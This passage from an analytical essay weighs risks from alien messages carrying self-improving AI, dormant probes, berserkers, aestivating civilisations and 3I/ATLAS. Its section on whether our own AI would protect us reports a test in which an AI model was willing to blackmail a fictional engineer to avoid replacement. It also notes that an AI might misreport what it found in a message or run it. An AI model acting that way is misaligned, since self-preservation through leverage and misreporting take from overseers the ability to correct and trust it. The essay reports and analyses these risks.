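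Shostak replied that there was little to worry about. According to iTnews' *ET could hack internet*, his reason was that radio searches average the incoming signal, which destroys any detailed message. That is less true now, because Breakthrough Listen's equipment can record the raw voltages from a telescope, which preserve the detail. MacMahon and Czech describe a 2023 rehearsal in which a European spacecraft transmitted a mock alien message and several large telescopes received it.

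Leech gave the better reply to Carrigan in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, concluding that an attack on computers the sender has never examined would almost certainly fail, even on assumptions generous to the sender, and that an asteroid impact is a far greater worry. This seems right. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) added that if a signal did work as a computer virus, we should suspect that it came from Earth.

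But in a second paper, published in 2006, Carrigan also suggested that a message might include bait that leads people to build something dangerous. Leech's argument does not cover this possibility. A sender could transmit data so easily, and in such quantity, that nobody could tell from the message what it was for. The same reader compared this to a Trojan horse. The sender describes a computer and a program, and people on Earth make them run, so the sender doesn't have to guess how our computers work.

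### Turchin's scenario

Turchin's 2018 paper develops the Trojan horse in detail. The message has five parts. A beacon, such as a star that the sender has visibly altered, attracts astronomers to a much fainter radio source beside it. This source repeats a long message that starts with a primer, a set of lessons in the sender's notation. An inducement gives people a reason to continue, perhaps a promise of cures, power over rivals or protection from some threat. The last two parts are a description of a simple computer and a program for it. Only the program is essential, and the other parts get people to find it, understand it and want to run it.

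A primer could begin with pictures. Eyes have evolved independently at least 50 times on Earth, so Turchin expects any species that builds radio receivers to recognise a flat image. The sender and receiver must also know the same electronic components. The sender can define a symbol by placing it beside a picture of a transistor, and a few symbols defined this way are enough for a circuit diagram.

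McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, describes how a message could teach a programming language, starting with arithmetic. If a message contains the lines 1 ? 2 = 3 and 2 ? 2 = 4, the reader can work out that the unknown sign means addition. More examples can introduce comparison, branching ("if this is true, do that") and storage, which are nearly all a programming language needs. Paul Fitzpatrick, then at MIT, developed a complete system of this type, CosmicOS, with only four basic symbols.

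The computer can be very simple because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Turchin's example is a Turing machine, a theoretical device with a tape and about six commands. An ordinary computer can imitate one very quickly, so nobody would have to build it.

In the scenario, the program is an AI that improves itself, gains control of material resources and turns the matter of the Solar System into transmitters for the same message. Turchin suggests that the first sender's motives could include research, removing competitors and a wish for immortality. The sender may not have intended any harm. A program designed only to study distant planets and report back could change as it was copied until it did little except spread, as a cancer does.

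Harm could also come from a message that contains no program. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes a scenario in which well-meaning aliens send information about their biology to help us protect ourselves against their diseases, and humans use it to create a disease. Any intent to harm would then come from the humans who misused the information.

Finding a program in a message would tell us little about the sender's motives, because honest senders have good reasons to include one. McConnell gives the example of a photograph of the Earth that fills 216 megabits raw and 3.2 megabits after heavy compression. At 100 bits a second, the raw picture takes 25 days to send and the compressed one takes nine hours. But compressed data look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack them, so the sender would have to include a program that does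 so. A program simulating a thousand objects orbiting the sender's star would fit into less than 100 kilobytes and would explain more than many pictures. McConnell would be surprised if a real message contained no programs.

### Why harmful messages might outnumber harmless ones

Turchin's argument depends on how much effort each kind of civilisation puts into sending messages, and does not require most civilisations to be hostile. Humanity has spent less than a million dollars on deliberate transmissions, about one hundred-millionth of its resources. A civilisation taken over by the program would spend most of its resources re-sending it, because the program disappears if nobody does. Turchin concludes that an infected civilisation would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one.

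Let r be that ratio, I the number of infected civilisations and H the number of healthy ones. The share of signals that are harmful is then

r × I / (r × I + H)

If r is ten million and there are one infected civilisation and ten million healthy ones, the share is one half, so a listener would be as likely to hear from the infected civilisation as from all the healthy ones together.

The weak point is r, which Turchin estimates from one civilisation at one moment in its history. Older civilisations may care more about contact than we do. If healthy civilisations typically devote 1% of their resources to transmitting, r cannot exceed 100, and in the same example only one signal in 100,000 would be harmful.

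The message must also find victims faster than its transmitters fail, as with an epidemic. The average number of civilisations that each infected one goes on to infect is

R = b × T × p

where b is the number of new technical civilisations that appear within range each year, T is the number of years for which a transmitter runs, and p is the chance that a new civilisation finds the message, understands it, runs the program and loses control. The message spreads only if R is greater than one. On the optimistic figures in Garrett's 2024 paper, one technical civilisation appears in the galaxy each century, so a transmitter that lasts a million years has 10,000 potential victims. It needs to succeed with only one of them. If civilisations appear once in a billion years, the same transmitter will probably never meet anyone.

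In Turchin's example, civilisations are 100 million light years apart, so the message could be copied 50 times in 5 billion years, counting only the time that signals spend travelling. At each step, the message must also reach a civilisation that has radio telescopes and computers but no strong AI of its own, a phase that Turchin expects to last a few decades. Transmitters would have to run for extremely long periods to reach many civilisations at that stage.

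The lack of detected signals is further evidence against the argument. Selection would favour loud messages as well as persuasive ones, and Turchin admits that we should then see many strong signals. SETI has examined few stars, but that only partly explains the absence. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* points out that many ordinary radio and optical surveys could have detected strong, continuous signals aimed at Earth by a nearby civilisation.

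A defender of the argument can answer that a clever sender would avoid being heard too early. When Karl Jansky identified radio waves from space in the early 1930s, no machine on Earth could have run the program, and people would have had decades to study the message before one could. Only civilisations with better telescopes would detect a fainter signal, and they would probably have computers too. This is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with a beacon designed to be conspicuous across millions of light years. The answer also explains the silence by assuming a sender with whatever preferences would produce it.

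### How far away the sender would have to be

A message is worth sending only if machines cannot arrive at nearly the same time. Turchin accepts that the strategy would be useless to a civilisation that could reach the near-light speeds in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, but describes two situations in which it would be useful.

In one scenario, nobody can travel between the stars, many civilisations share our galaxy, and their AI is above the human level but not superintelligent. We could then infer nothing from the untouched Solar System about whether we have neighbours. Without that evidence, Sandberg and colleagues' estimate gives a nearly even chance that there is at least one other civilisation in the galaxy. But Turchin's scenario requires many civilisations, and its more limited AI would also be less dangerous.

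In the second situation, galaxy-sized civilisations lie about 100 million light years apart and their machines travel at 10% to 50% of the speed of light. Their signals would reach us 100 million to 900 million years before their machines. But at those speeds, if the civilisations changed how their galaxies look, we would probably already see at least one of them. This situation therefore requires civilisations that want us to notice their message but rebuild their galaxies in ways we don't detect.

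Distance is a smaller obstacle. With the same antennas, the power needed for a given data rate grows with the square of the distance. If one megawatt is enough to send a message 50 light years, sending it 100 million light years at the same rate would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts. That is roughly a hundred-millionth of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that captured most of its star's light could send to a great many galaxies at once.

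### Whether an AI would fit into a message

The program also has to be short enough to send. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations* estimates that current technology could carry about 100 bits a second between stars. Turchin assumes the same rate and says it delivers about a gigabit a year, although the correct figure is about three gigabits.

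Other links could be faster. Centauri Dreams calculates that a laser signal with 20 colours, each flashing ten times a second with ten bits per flash, would carry 2,000 bits a second. Carrigan assumed 100,000 bits a second between two dishes the size of the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, 305 metres across, and Leech did not dispute that part of the argument.

The table gives the time needed to send one complete copy.

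| Content | Size in bits | At 100 bits a second | At 2,000 bits a second | At a megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving program of 300 kilobytes | 2.4 million | 7 hours | 20 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Brain-related part of the human genome, as Turchin estimates it | 120 million | 14 days | 17 hours | 2 minutes |
| Whole human genome | 6 billion | 2 years | 5 weeks | 100 minutes |
| AI model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 2,500 years | 127 years | 93 days |

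The figure for the whole genome counts two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs. Carrigan estimated the genome's effective information content at only 0.05 gigabytes, which would take about six weeks to send at 100 bits a second.

The first two rows draw on Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, an earlier version of the argument. The paper suggests that a "seed AI", the smallest program able to improve itself without limit, might need only hundreds of kilobytes. Nobody has written such a program. The evidence that one could be small is the human genome, which would fit into a two-year message at the slowest rate yet specifies a brain that can learn almost anything. But this comparison makes a small seed AI seem more plausible than it should, because a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and the brain it specifies needs many years of experience before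 it can do anything dangerous.

The trillion-parameter model is so much larger because its parameters store what it has already learned. A sender must therefore choose between a short program that has to learn on Earth and a long one that arrives trained. At 100 bits a second, the long program is hardly a threat to a civilisation at our stage, since we would finish recording it around the year 4500. At a megabit a second, it could arrive in about three months. The assumption that the program is small therefore matters mainly for slow links.

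### Whether anyone could certify a message as safe

People who received a program would presumably want to check it before running it. *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) argues that no check could make them certain it was safe. People can print pictures and plain text and study them on paper, where the only danger is their meaning. But large diagrams, long calculations and compressed data can take billions of steps to work through, so a computer has to process them, and it would then be executing instructions that the sender wrote. Even a mathematical article can be a program, since TeX, the typesetting system many mathematicians use, is a full programming language.

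Computer science supports the general claim. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish, and the same limit applies to almost every other question about what programs do. But it may still be possible to check particular programs. Engineers could read a short routine for unpacking pictures, understand it and write their own version without ever running the original. The argument is much stronger for a large AI, which might consist of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Hippke and Learned also doubt that people could keep an AI more intelligent than themselves confined indefinitely.

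They infer that anyone who will accept no risk has to destroy a complex message. But they themselves judge the risk to be very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage to read an incoming message", although readers often think they advise destroying it. They give no calculation for either judgement. The proof-like part of the paper shows only that the risk is above zero, which is also true of most things people do.

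Hippke and Learned recommend that humans who transmit should never send code, so that their message needs no advanced computer. A sender who wanted to be trusted might follow the same rule, which is why the reader who proposed the Trojan horse comparison expected benevolent messages to be relatively simple. McConnell's case for compression favours sending programs, because a civilisation that sends none can say far less.

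### Objections to the scenario

Besides the problem of unknown computers, sceptics ask how anyone could understand a stream of symbols without sharing a language or surroundings with the sender. Human translators can point at an object that both sides can see, but the sender of a radio message cannot.

Experiments suggest that a message from another civilisation would be difficult, but not always impossible, to decipher. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a blind test in which Busch wrote a 75-kilobit message and Reddick deciphered it accurately with minimal additional information. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a test in which the public tried to decipher a pretend message of 1,902,341 bits. That number factorises as 7 × 359 × 757, which points to seven pictures of 359 by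 757 dots. Heller concluded that the internet could help people interpret a real message.

The 2023 mock message from the art project *A Sign in Space* was harder to decode. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that 5,000 volunteers extracted it from the raw recordings within ten days. A father and daughter decoded it a year later. DePaulis's *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* explains that a picture of five amino acids appeared only after they ran the data through a cellular automaton, a simple rule that changes a grid of cells step by step. ESA said the picture's meaning was still open to interpretation.

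In all three tests, humans wrote for other humans, so the results probably overstate how easily we could read an alien message. But the artists made their message a puzzle, while a sender in Turchin's scenario would want to be understood. The last test also shows that people who cannot read a message will try running programs on it.

Another objection is that a program breaks if a few bits go missing, and a sender knows nothing about our weather, our telescopes or the hours at which we listen. Repeating the message solves much of this problem. Suppose one bit in 100 arrives wrong at random, and people record a 6-gigabit message thirteen times and take the majority value for each bit. The chance of any error remaining is then about 10%. At 100 bits a second, thirteen copies would take 25 years. McConnell points out that engineers already use much more efficient error-correcting codes, which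 can also recover data lost in long interruptions. The sender would first have to explain the code in plain form, which gives the receiver more to decipher correctly.

Computing power may be a harder limit. A small program that has to learn everything from scratch might need far more computation than a private individual could afford. A trained model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each needs a terabyte of memory, which is too much for most home computers but not for a company or a government.

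The main reply to all these objections is that people would be trying to make the program work. Thousands of engineers would repair and translate a message they recognised as a program and supply it with hardware, whereas an alien virus would have no such help. If the program's text became public, someone would probably run it out of curiosity, ambition or fear that a rival would do so first. If 10,000 groups had a copy and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of running it, the probability that at least one would do so would be 99.995%.

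That calculation is persuasive if 10,000 groups can run the program. If the program needs a data centre, only a few dozen organisations may qualify, and at the same odds the probability drops to a few per cent. Running the program also doesn't guarantee that it will work, because every part of the message has to survive the journey and the translation, and the sender gets no feedback on what went wrong.

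### Listening compared with sending

Turchin considers listening more dangerous than transmitting, although the published debate has paid far more attention to transmitting. The first reason is that a message sent today could bring a reply within a century only from a civilisation within 50 light years, whereas a harmful message may already be arriving. The second, already a factor in Turchin and Denkenberger's ranking, is that we can receive messages from much farther away than we can send them, so a single hostile sender among billions of galaxies could be enough to harm us. The third is that selection would have made the messages in circulation more harmful, while no similar process applies to the civilisations that receive ours.

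The first two reasons are sound but limited. The third depends on the selection argument and so has the same problems. The comparison also omits an advantage of listening. A received program does nothing until someone runs it, whereas a civilisation that decided to attack after hearing from us could do so without any further action on our part.

Hiding would not protect us from a message that a distant civilisation sends to everyone. Transmitting would add little risk, except that a nearby civilisation could use what we sent to design a message specifically for us. The article in Scientific American proposes sending aliens a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text. This would teach them a good deal about our computers and languages, and Leech's argument depends on their knowing neither. The aliens would also be receiving the kind of message that Hippke and Learned say nobody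 can certify as safe.

A ban on SETI would offer only partial protection, because other astronomers might record an artificial signal while looking for something else. They would be unlikely to run it by accident, since they would first have to realise that it was a program. The decisive precaution would concern what people do after they realise this, and Turchin wants a rule against running the program at all. Whether to keep such a message secret or publish it is a separate dispute, which bears on the international rules for announcing a detection.

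### Whether our own AI would protect us

Turchin thinks the danger is mainly to civilisations without strong AI, because a strong AI could recognise a harmful program as antivirus software does. The safest course would therefore be to postpone SETI until humanity has a strong AI. Turchin doubts that astronomers would agree, and admits that our AI might lose to an alien one that had developed for millions of years.

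Much of the capability Turchin was waiting for now exists. By late 2026, leading AI systems can often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could help people translate an alien program, describe its parts and rewrite the simple ones. Turing's limit still applies to machines that check programs, as it does to people.

An AI that guards against such messages also has to be reliable, and current AI often isn't. Cooper cites a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 was willing to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Newer models exist, but methods for controlling and monitoring AI are still imperfect. An AI that pursues its own goals might misreport what it found in the message or have reasons to run the program.

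Progress in AI has in some respects made a civilisation like ours more exposed. Companies now own the hardware to run very large models, so the objection about computing power is much weaker. People have also grown used to running programs that nobody fully understands. McConnell warned of this in 2021, comparing an alien AI to the human-made systems that already behaved as black boxes. Turchin's vulnerable phase will end only if people have AI that is both capable and trustworthy, and at present their AI is more capable than trustworthy.

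### When running the program might be rational

Turchin also describes a case in which people should run the program. Suppose that 99% of civilisations at our stage die out, so we have a 1% chance of survival. If running the program has a 50% chance of saving us and a 50% chance of killing us, it makes our survival 50 times more likely.

If survival is all that matters, running the program is better whenever the chance that it saves us exceeds the chance that we survive without it. Turchin gives no evidence for either number. The 50% is especially hard to accept alongside the selection argument, which implies that harmful messages should be common. The figure matches the example of one infected civilisation among ten million healthy ones, but that example was only an illustration.

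The selection formula can show how much depends on it. We keep Turchin's ratio of ten million and assume, generously, that every message from a healthy civilisation would save us.

| Infected civilisations | Chance that a message saves us |
|---|---|
| 1 for every 10 million healthy ones | 50% |
| 1 for every million | 9% |
| 1 for every 100,000 | 1% |

In the last row, running the program in the message no longer offers an advantage, even to a civilisation with only a 1% chance of surviving without it. If our chance without it is 80%, infected civilisations would have to be rarer than one in 40 million for running it to make sense.

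Turchin adds that receiving such a message would be a bad sign. Sending harmful messages works best when new civilisations keep appearing and most die before they can expand or send messages. Discovering a harmful message should therefore lower our estimate of our own prospects, which makes the gamble look better, but it is also evidence that harmful messages are being sent, which makes the gamble look worse. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

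Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, is much more hopeful and presents contact as protection against the risks humanity creates for itself. A friendly civilisation might, for instance, tell us how young civilisations usually fail. Borisenko expects cooperative civilisations to dominate the galaxy because they can defend one another, and considers it almost certain that one lives within 100 light years. But the search strategy covers only benevolent senders, so it cannot help determine whether a particular sender is benevolent. Borisenko also concedes that a receiver could not physically verify what a message says.

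People could postpone the decision, although both arguments include only the options of running the program now or never running it. If the message repeats for years, people could study it first and keep a copy in case their situation became desperate. Waiting would do great harm only if the catastrophe came without warning or someone else ran the program first.

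## Dormant probes and weapons left in or near the Solar System

A machine that reached the Solar System long ago would not need human help to act, unlike a harmful message, which does nothing until people run it. It could have arrived at any time in the past four and a half billion years, whereas an approaching wave of machines is very unlikely to arrive this century.

### Bracewell's probes and the search for them

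The idea of a waiting probe began as a hopeful one. Bracewell's *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960) argued that beaming radio signals at other stars would be a poor way to find new civilisations. If the nearest advanced civilisation is 100 light years away, it has about a thousand suitable stars within that distance, and for most of those stars' history nobody near them could have received a signal. The civilisation could instead send each star a small probe, powered by starlight and armoured against meteorites, to orbit at a temperate distance and wait for a civilisation to appear.

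The probe would listen for local radio and repeat what it heard, to be sure of using a frequency somebody was listening to. People on Earth would notice echoes of their own broadcasts, seconds or minutes late. If they repeated the echo, the probe would begin its message. Scientists had reported such echoes in the 1920s, although Benford (2019), in *Looking for Lurkers*, says the behaviour of radio waves in the Earth's magnetic field explains them better. Bracewell also thought a first probe might only listen and report home, in which case news of human radio could already have been on its way for decades.

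Freitas (1983) argued in *If They Are Here, Where Are They?* that a search could hope to find only probes whose makers did not care whether we found them. He reasoned that we would already have found any probe that skilled makers wanted us to find, and that we will never find one they wanted to hide. He estimated that a probe of the remaining kind would measure 1 to 10 metres, because it would need a large telescope to watch the ground and enough bulk to survive meteoroids for at least a hundred thousand years.

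Some of the first searches covered the Lagrangian points of the Earth and Moon, where the gravity of the two bodies lets a small object keep its position with little fuel. Freitas and Valdes (1980) described a preliminary survey in *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects*. They then took 137 photographic plates with a telescope in Arizona in 1981 and 1982 and found nothing, as they report in *A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points* (Valdes and Freitas, 1983). At three of the five points, the plates would have shown an object of 1 to 3 metres if it was about as reflective as the Moon and moved at one of the speeds they allowed for.

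Benford calls a hidden observing probe a "lurker" and suggests looking for one on the asteroids that share the Earth's orbit. These asteroids take a year to go round the Sun and regularly come close to Earth. An asteroid would also give a probe raw material, a firm anchor and somewhere to hide. Benford's favourite candidate is Kamoʻoalewa, which is 40 to 100 metres across and never comes closer to Earth than about 5 million kilometres. China had just announced a mission to it when Benford wrote.

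These asteroids, however, are poor places for a probe to wait for very long. On average they share the Earth's orbit for about 330,000 years, and Kamoʻoalewa entered its present path only a century ago. A probe watching the Earth since the time of the dinosaurs would have had to change asteroids about two hundred times. Benford accepts that the asteroid belt is far more stable, but thinks it is too cold, dim and distant for good observation.

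### How little the searches exclude

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out how confident we can be that a region contains no probe after a search has found none. Let f be the share of the region that people have examined finely enough to show the probe, and let Θ be the odds against a probe before anyone looked. Bayes' theorem then gives

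P(no probe) = Θ / (Θ + 1 − f)

If the images are coarser than the probe, f is zero, however much of the region they cover. With even odds at the start (Θ = 1), the formula becomes 1/(2 − f), so the confidence rises from 50% before any search to 100% after a complete one. The table applies this formula to their estimates of f for probes of 1 to 10 metres. The last column gives the sharpest maps that Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) list in *The Search for Technosignatures*.

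| Region | Share searched, 2011 estimate | Confidence that no probe is there | Sharpest maps, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70–100% | 77–100% | – |
| Moon | up to 50% | up to 67% | 0.5 m |
| Mars | up to 10% | up to 53% | 1 m for 1% of the surface, 100 m for the whole planet |
| Asteroid belt and beyond | up to 0.1% | 50% | 410 m for the dwarf planet Ceres; about 10 km for the moons of Uranus |

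Mars appears less thoroughly searched on the newer figures than in the 2011 estimate. If only 1% of the surface counts as searched, the confidence that Mars has no probes is 50.3%, barely above the 50% assumed before any search.

The Moon is harder to judge. Benford is fairly confident that it has no alien probes, because teams have studied images of nearly all of it and seen only human equipment. Vidal and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody has yet searched the whole set of images systematically, although computer programs can pick out an Apollo landing site. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu add that a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder would look alike. If the images cover the whole Moon but an analyst would recognise only half of all probes in them, f is effectively a half and the confidence is still 67%.

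These percentages assume even odds before any search, and nobody has a good reason to assume that, so they don't give the actual chance that a probe exists. Even odds for each of ten separate regions would imply a 99.9% chance of a probe in at least one of them. Someone who starts at a thousand to one against a probe in a region is already 99.9% confident, before any search, that the region is empty. The method does show that searches have so far done very little to change what anyone believed beforehand.

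The answer also depends on the assumed size of the probe. Vidal and colleagues point out that technology tends to shrink and that light probes are easier to send between stars. For a probe a few millimetres across, f is practically zero even for the Moon. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes examining a cubic metre of lunar soil for microscopic debris from past civilisations.

Near the Earth, thousands of satellites and millions of pieces of debris glint in sunlight, which makes an alien probe hard to pick out. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, avoid this problem by looking inside the Earth's shadow, where a flash must come from something that emits its own light. In images from a survey telescope in California, they found events that matched no catalogue, but could not show that any were artificial.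 The method would also miss any machine that was switched off, as a dormant probe might be.

Other researchers have examined photographs taken before the first satellite launch in 1957. Vidal and colleagues describe a plate from April 1950 with nine points of light that do not appear in pictures taken half an hour earlier and six days later. Villarroel's team reported fewer such points than expected inside the Earth's shadow, as would be expected if they were sunlight reflected from objects in orbit. One analysis argues that the points could be flaws in the photographic emulsion, and a 2026 study by Watters and others disputes the shadow result. Nobody has confirmed an artefact by any of these methods.

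### Berserkers and their triggers

The idea of hostile probes comes from science fiction. Fred Saberhagen's berserkers are self-replicating war machines that have outlived their makers and destroy life wherever they find it. In 1983 the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin discussed "deadly probes" as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox. If machines homed in on the radio signals of every young civilisation and destroyed it, we would not hear from anyone.

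Turchin and Denkenberger describe a scenario in which dormant machines wait until humanity crosses some unknown threshold. The threshold might be radio or self-improving AI, which an older machine could see as a future rival. They expect such a probe to be small and perhaps disguised as an asteroid.

A dormant weapon would have no obvious reason to wait. A machine built to prevent rivals could have sterilised the Earth while only microbes lived here, with no risk of resistance. Waiting for a trigger makes sense only if the machine's makers tolerated life but not technology, or wanted to study life for as long as it was harmless. Such makers are possible, but they are a small subset of hostile ones.

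Sandberg and Armstrong analysed the scenario in a 2013 conference poster. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, they considered it unlikely because we are still alive and because astronomers see no wars between probes. If one civilisation can fill the galaxy with killer machines, others should be able to as well, and the machines would presumably fight. The absence of visible wars is therefore evidence against many civilisations having built such machines, but hardly against a single civilisation having built them first and then prevented all others from doing so. Fights between small machines might also be invisible from Earth.

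Our survival is difficult to use as evidence against such machines, because we could not be here to observe an attack that had wiped us out. The argument from the ages of stars, which limits how often a wave of machines can arrive, helps here too, since Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that 75% of stars in the habitable part of the galaxy are older than the Sun. But it is evidence only against machines that attack any living planet, because machines that wait until life builds a radio before attacking would not change when civilisations appear.

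The period since the invention of radio is different because people were alive when it began. Radio waves cross the planetary region in hours, so anyone who believed in a radio trigger could have predicted an attack within a few years, but none came. Philosophers often compare such cases to a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner can reasonably conclude that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have concluded anything if they had killed him.

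Suppose there is a 1% chance that a berserker is in or near the Solar System, and that its trigger is equally likely to be radio, nuclear explosions, spaceflight, self-improving AI or self-replicating probes. Humanity has passed the first three thresholds. If survival counts as evidence, the chance that a berserker is still waiting drops to 0.4%. If it doesn't, the chance stays at 1%, and the trigger must be one of the remaining two. Survival doesn't reduce the danger from those two thresholds on either view, because that danger was 0.4% from the start. The calculation also assumes that the berserker would react promptly. A probe that had to request instructions from a star 100 light years away would wait 200 years for a reply.

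Sending messages to other stars would make little difference to a probe already in the Solar System, since it would already be receiving our radar and broadcasts, and falling silent now would be too late for the same reason. Benford therefore sees no objection to aiming radar, and even messages, at nearby asteroids. One suggestion is to send an asteroid a photograph of itself, which would tell any probe there that we see it.

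Benford is right that a lurker would already know we exist, but it would not know that we had found it. If it is set to act when discovered, that photograph is about the most dangerous message anyone could send. The probability of this is tiny, but passive observation with telescopes avoids the risk altogether, because a probe cannot tell that someone is looking at it.

### Remnants without a living owner

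A dangerous machine need not belong to anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a civilisation's AI might crash and leave behind half-intelligent fragments with absurd goals, or that simple replicators might drift between the stars as dust and turn solid matter into copies of themselves. Such replicators cannot have been active here for long, since the Moon and the asteroids are intact. If they are still on their way, they are as unlikely to arrive this century as any other wave. The remaining possibility is a weapon that never went off in an old war, which Turchin and Denkenberger compare to a land mine.

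Archaeologists might also find an artefact containing a stored program, which would raise the same problem as a program in a radio message, with fewer obstacles for the sender. A large AI model, which could take centuries to arrive over a slow radio link, would fit on a memory card that weighs less than a gram. The artefact could include a computer to run the program, so nobody would have to translate it.

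A dormant artefact has to survive. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that a system that keeps adding backup copies, even very slowly, has a chance of lasting indefinitely. Only a working machine could make those copies. Cosmic rays and meteoroids would degrade a dead archive, and the older it was, the less likely it would be to hold a program that anyone could run.

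The Moon is the best place to look for remains, because it has no weather and almost no erosion. On Earth, artefacts more than about four million years old would probably be gone, according to a study that Vidal and colleagues cite. *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017) points out that the makers of an old artefact might have come from the Solar System, perhaps from Earth. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* suggests looking for isotopes left by artificial nuclear power, and predicts that discoveries will come as a side effect of mining the Moon and asteroids. If so, a mining crew might have to decide what to do with an unknown machine, and precautions written only for astronomers would not cover them.

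### Civilisations that wait for a colder universe

The aestivation hypothesis gives a reason why an old civilisation might be present but inactive. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suppose that advanced civilisations mainly want to compute, since almost any goal involves processing information. Computers must sometimes erase data, if only to correct errors, and physics sets a minimum energy for each erased bit:

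E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings into which the computer releases its heat. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, or 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, the temperature will fall to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. The same energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. It would also be sensible to start computing in 270 billion years, at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, when cooling stops reducing the error rate. The gain would then be only about 300 million times, which is still large for a civilisation that can stay dormant until then.

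Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation could sleep while the stars burn, because a star loses less than a thousandth of its mass as light and putting it out would hardly be worth the effort. Other losses are larger, such as matter thrown out when galaxies collide. A civilisation that wanted to keep all its mass would prevent these collisions, and we would see it doing so. We don't see this, so any sleepers must have more modest aims or be content with their own neighbourhood.

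The danger comes from the automatic systems a sleeping civilisation would want in place to stop newcomers from using up its resources, for instance by banning self-replicating probes. Turchin and Denkenberger add that these systems would have to prevent self-improving AI. As Sandberg and colleagues recognise, the systems cannot be designed to stop every new civilisation from arising, because then we would not exist. They would have to tolerate us up to some limit, so the hypothesis explains why they would wait, which the berserker story did not.

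Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit means moving its disorder somewhere else, and the formula gives the energy needed to move it into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of things that are not in equilibrium with each other. If a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one, the heat flowing between them can power the erasure, and the cold object can absorb the disorder. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space.

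A civilisation can therefore compute now without giving up any later gain. It benefits from waiting only once it controls all the matter within reach and has brought that matter to a uniform temperature. Until then, the cooling of the universe is another reason to seize as much matter as possible.

This removes the hypothesis's main argument, at least for a civilisation that can handle matter as efficiently as physics allows. Bennett and colleagues concede that their model, like the one they criticise, leaves out features of an expanding universe. Guards could also exist for other reasons, such as a wish to protect young planets. But a civilisation that cared mostly about computing would have good reason to use the Solar System at once, and no civilisation has done so.

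### 3I/ATLAS

Astronomers got a real object on which to test such ideas on 1 July 2025, when the ATLAS survey, which looks for asteroids that might hit the Earth, discovered 3I/ATLAS. It was the third object from another star seen passing through the Solar System, after 'Oumuamua in 2017 and Borisov in 2019.

*Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb, 2025), written within weeks of the object's discovery, examined the hypothesis that it was a probe, possibly a hostile one. The paper drew on the dark forest hypothesis, the idea that civilisations stay silent because others that notice them may destroy them as a precaution. Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and said that 3I/ATLAS was by far most likely a natural object, probably a comet.

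Their case rested on several coincidences. The object's path lay within 5 degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit, though it travelled in the opposite direction, and they put the chance of this at 0.2%. It would also pass fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, and they put the chance of that at 0.005%. When it was nearest the Sun, on 29 October, the Sun would hide it from the Earth, so a spacecraft could brake there unseen. It also seemed to give off no gas. If it was bare rock, its brightness implied a diameter of about 20 kilometres, and an object that large should be extremely rare.

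The 0.005% figure greatly understates how likely such close alignments are by chance. Hibberd and colleagues estimated the chance of each of the three planets lining up so closely with the object (5.5%, 4.0% and 2.2%) and multiplied the three figures. But the product of three random percentages is often small, and the chance of getting one this low is about 0.3%, some sixty times higher. They also chose the three planets after seeing the path. If any three of the eight planets would have seemed just as remarkable, the chance could be as high as 16%. They themselves warn that people see patterns in random data, and that three interstellar objects are too few to show what is normal.

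The paper also made testable predictions. The best time for a probe or weapon from the object to reach the Earth would be between 21 November and 5 December 2025. If the object itself were using a light sail to steer for Jupiter, it would accelerate at about 1.2 millimetres per second squared at the Earth's distance from the Sun, roughly 240 times the unexplained acceleration of 'Oumuamua.

Nothing arrived on those dates. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) reports that observations showed 3I/ATLAS was active like a comet, with an unusual mix of isotopes that fits an origin somewhere cold and distant. This activity removed two of the coincidences, because the object did give off gas, and the solid body no longer had to be 20 kilometres wide once the light reflected by the surrounding gas and dust was taken into account.

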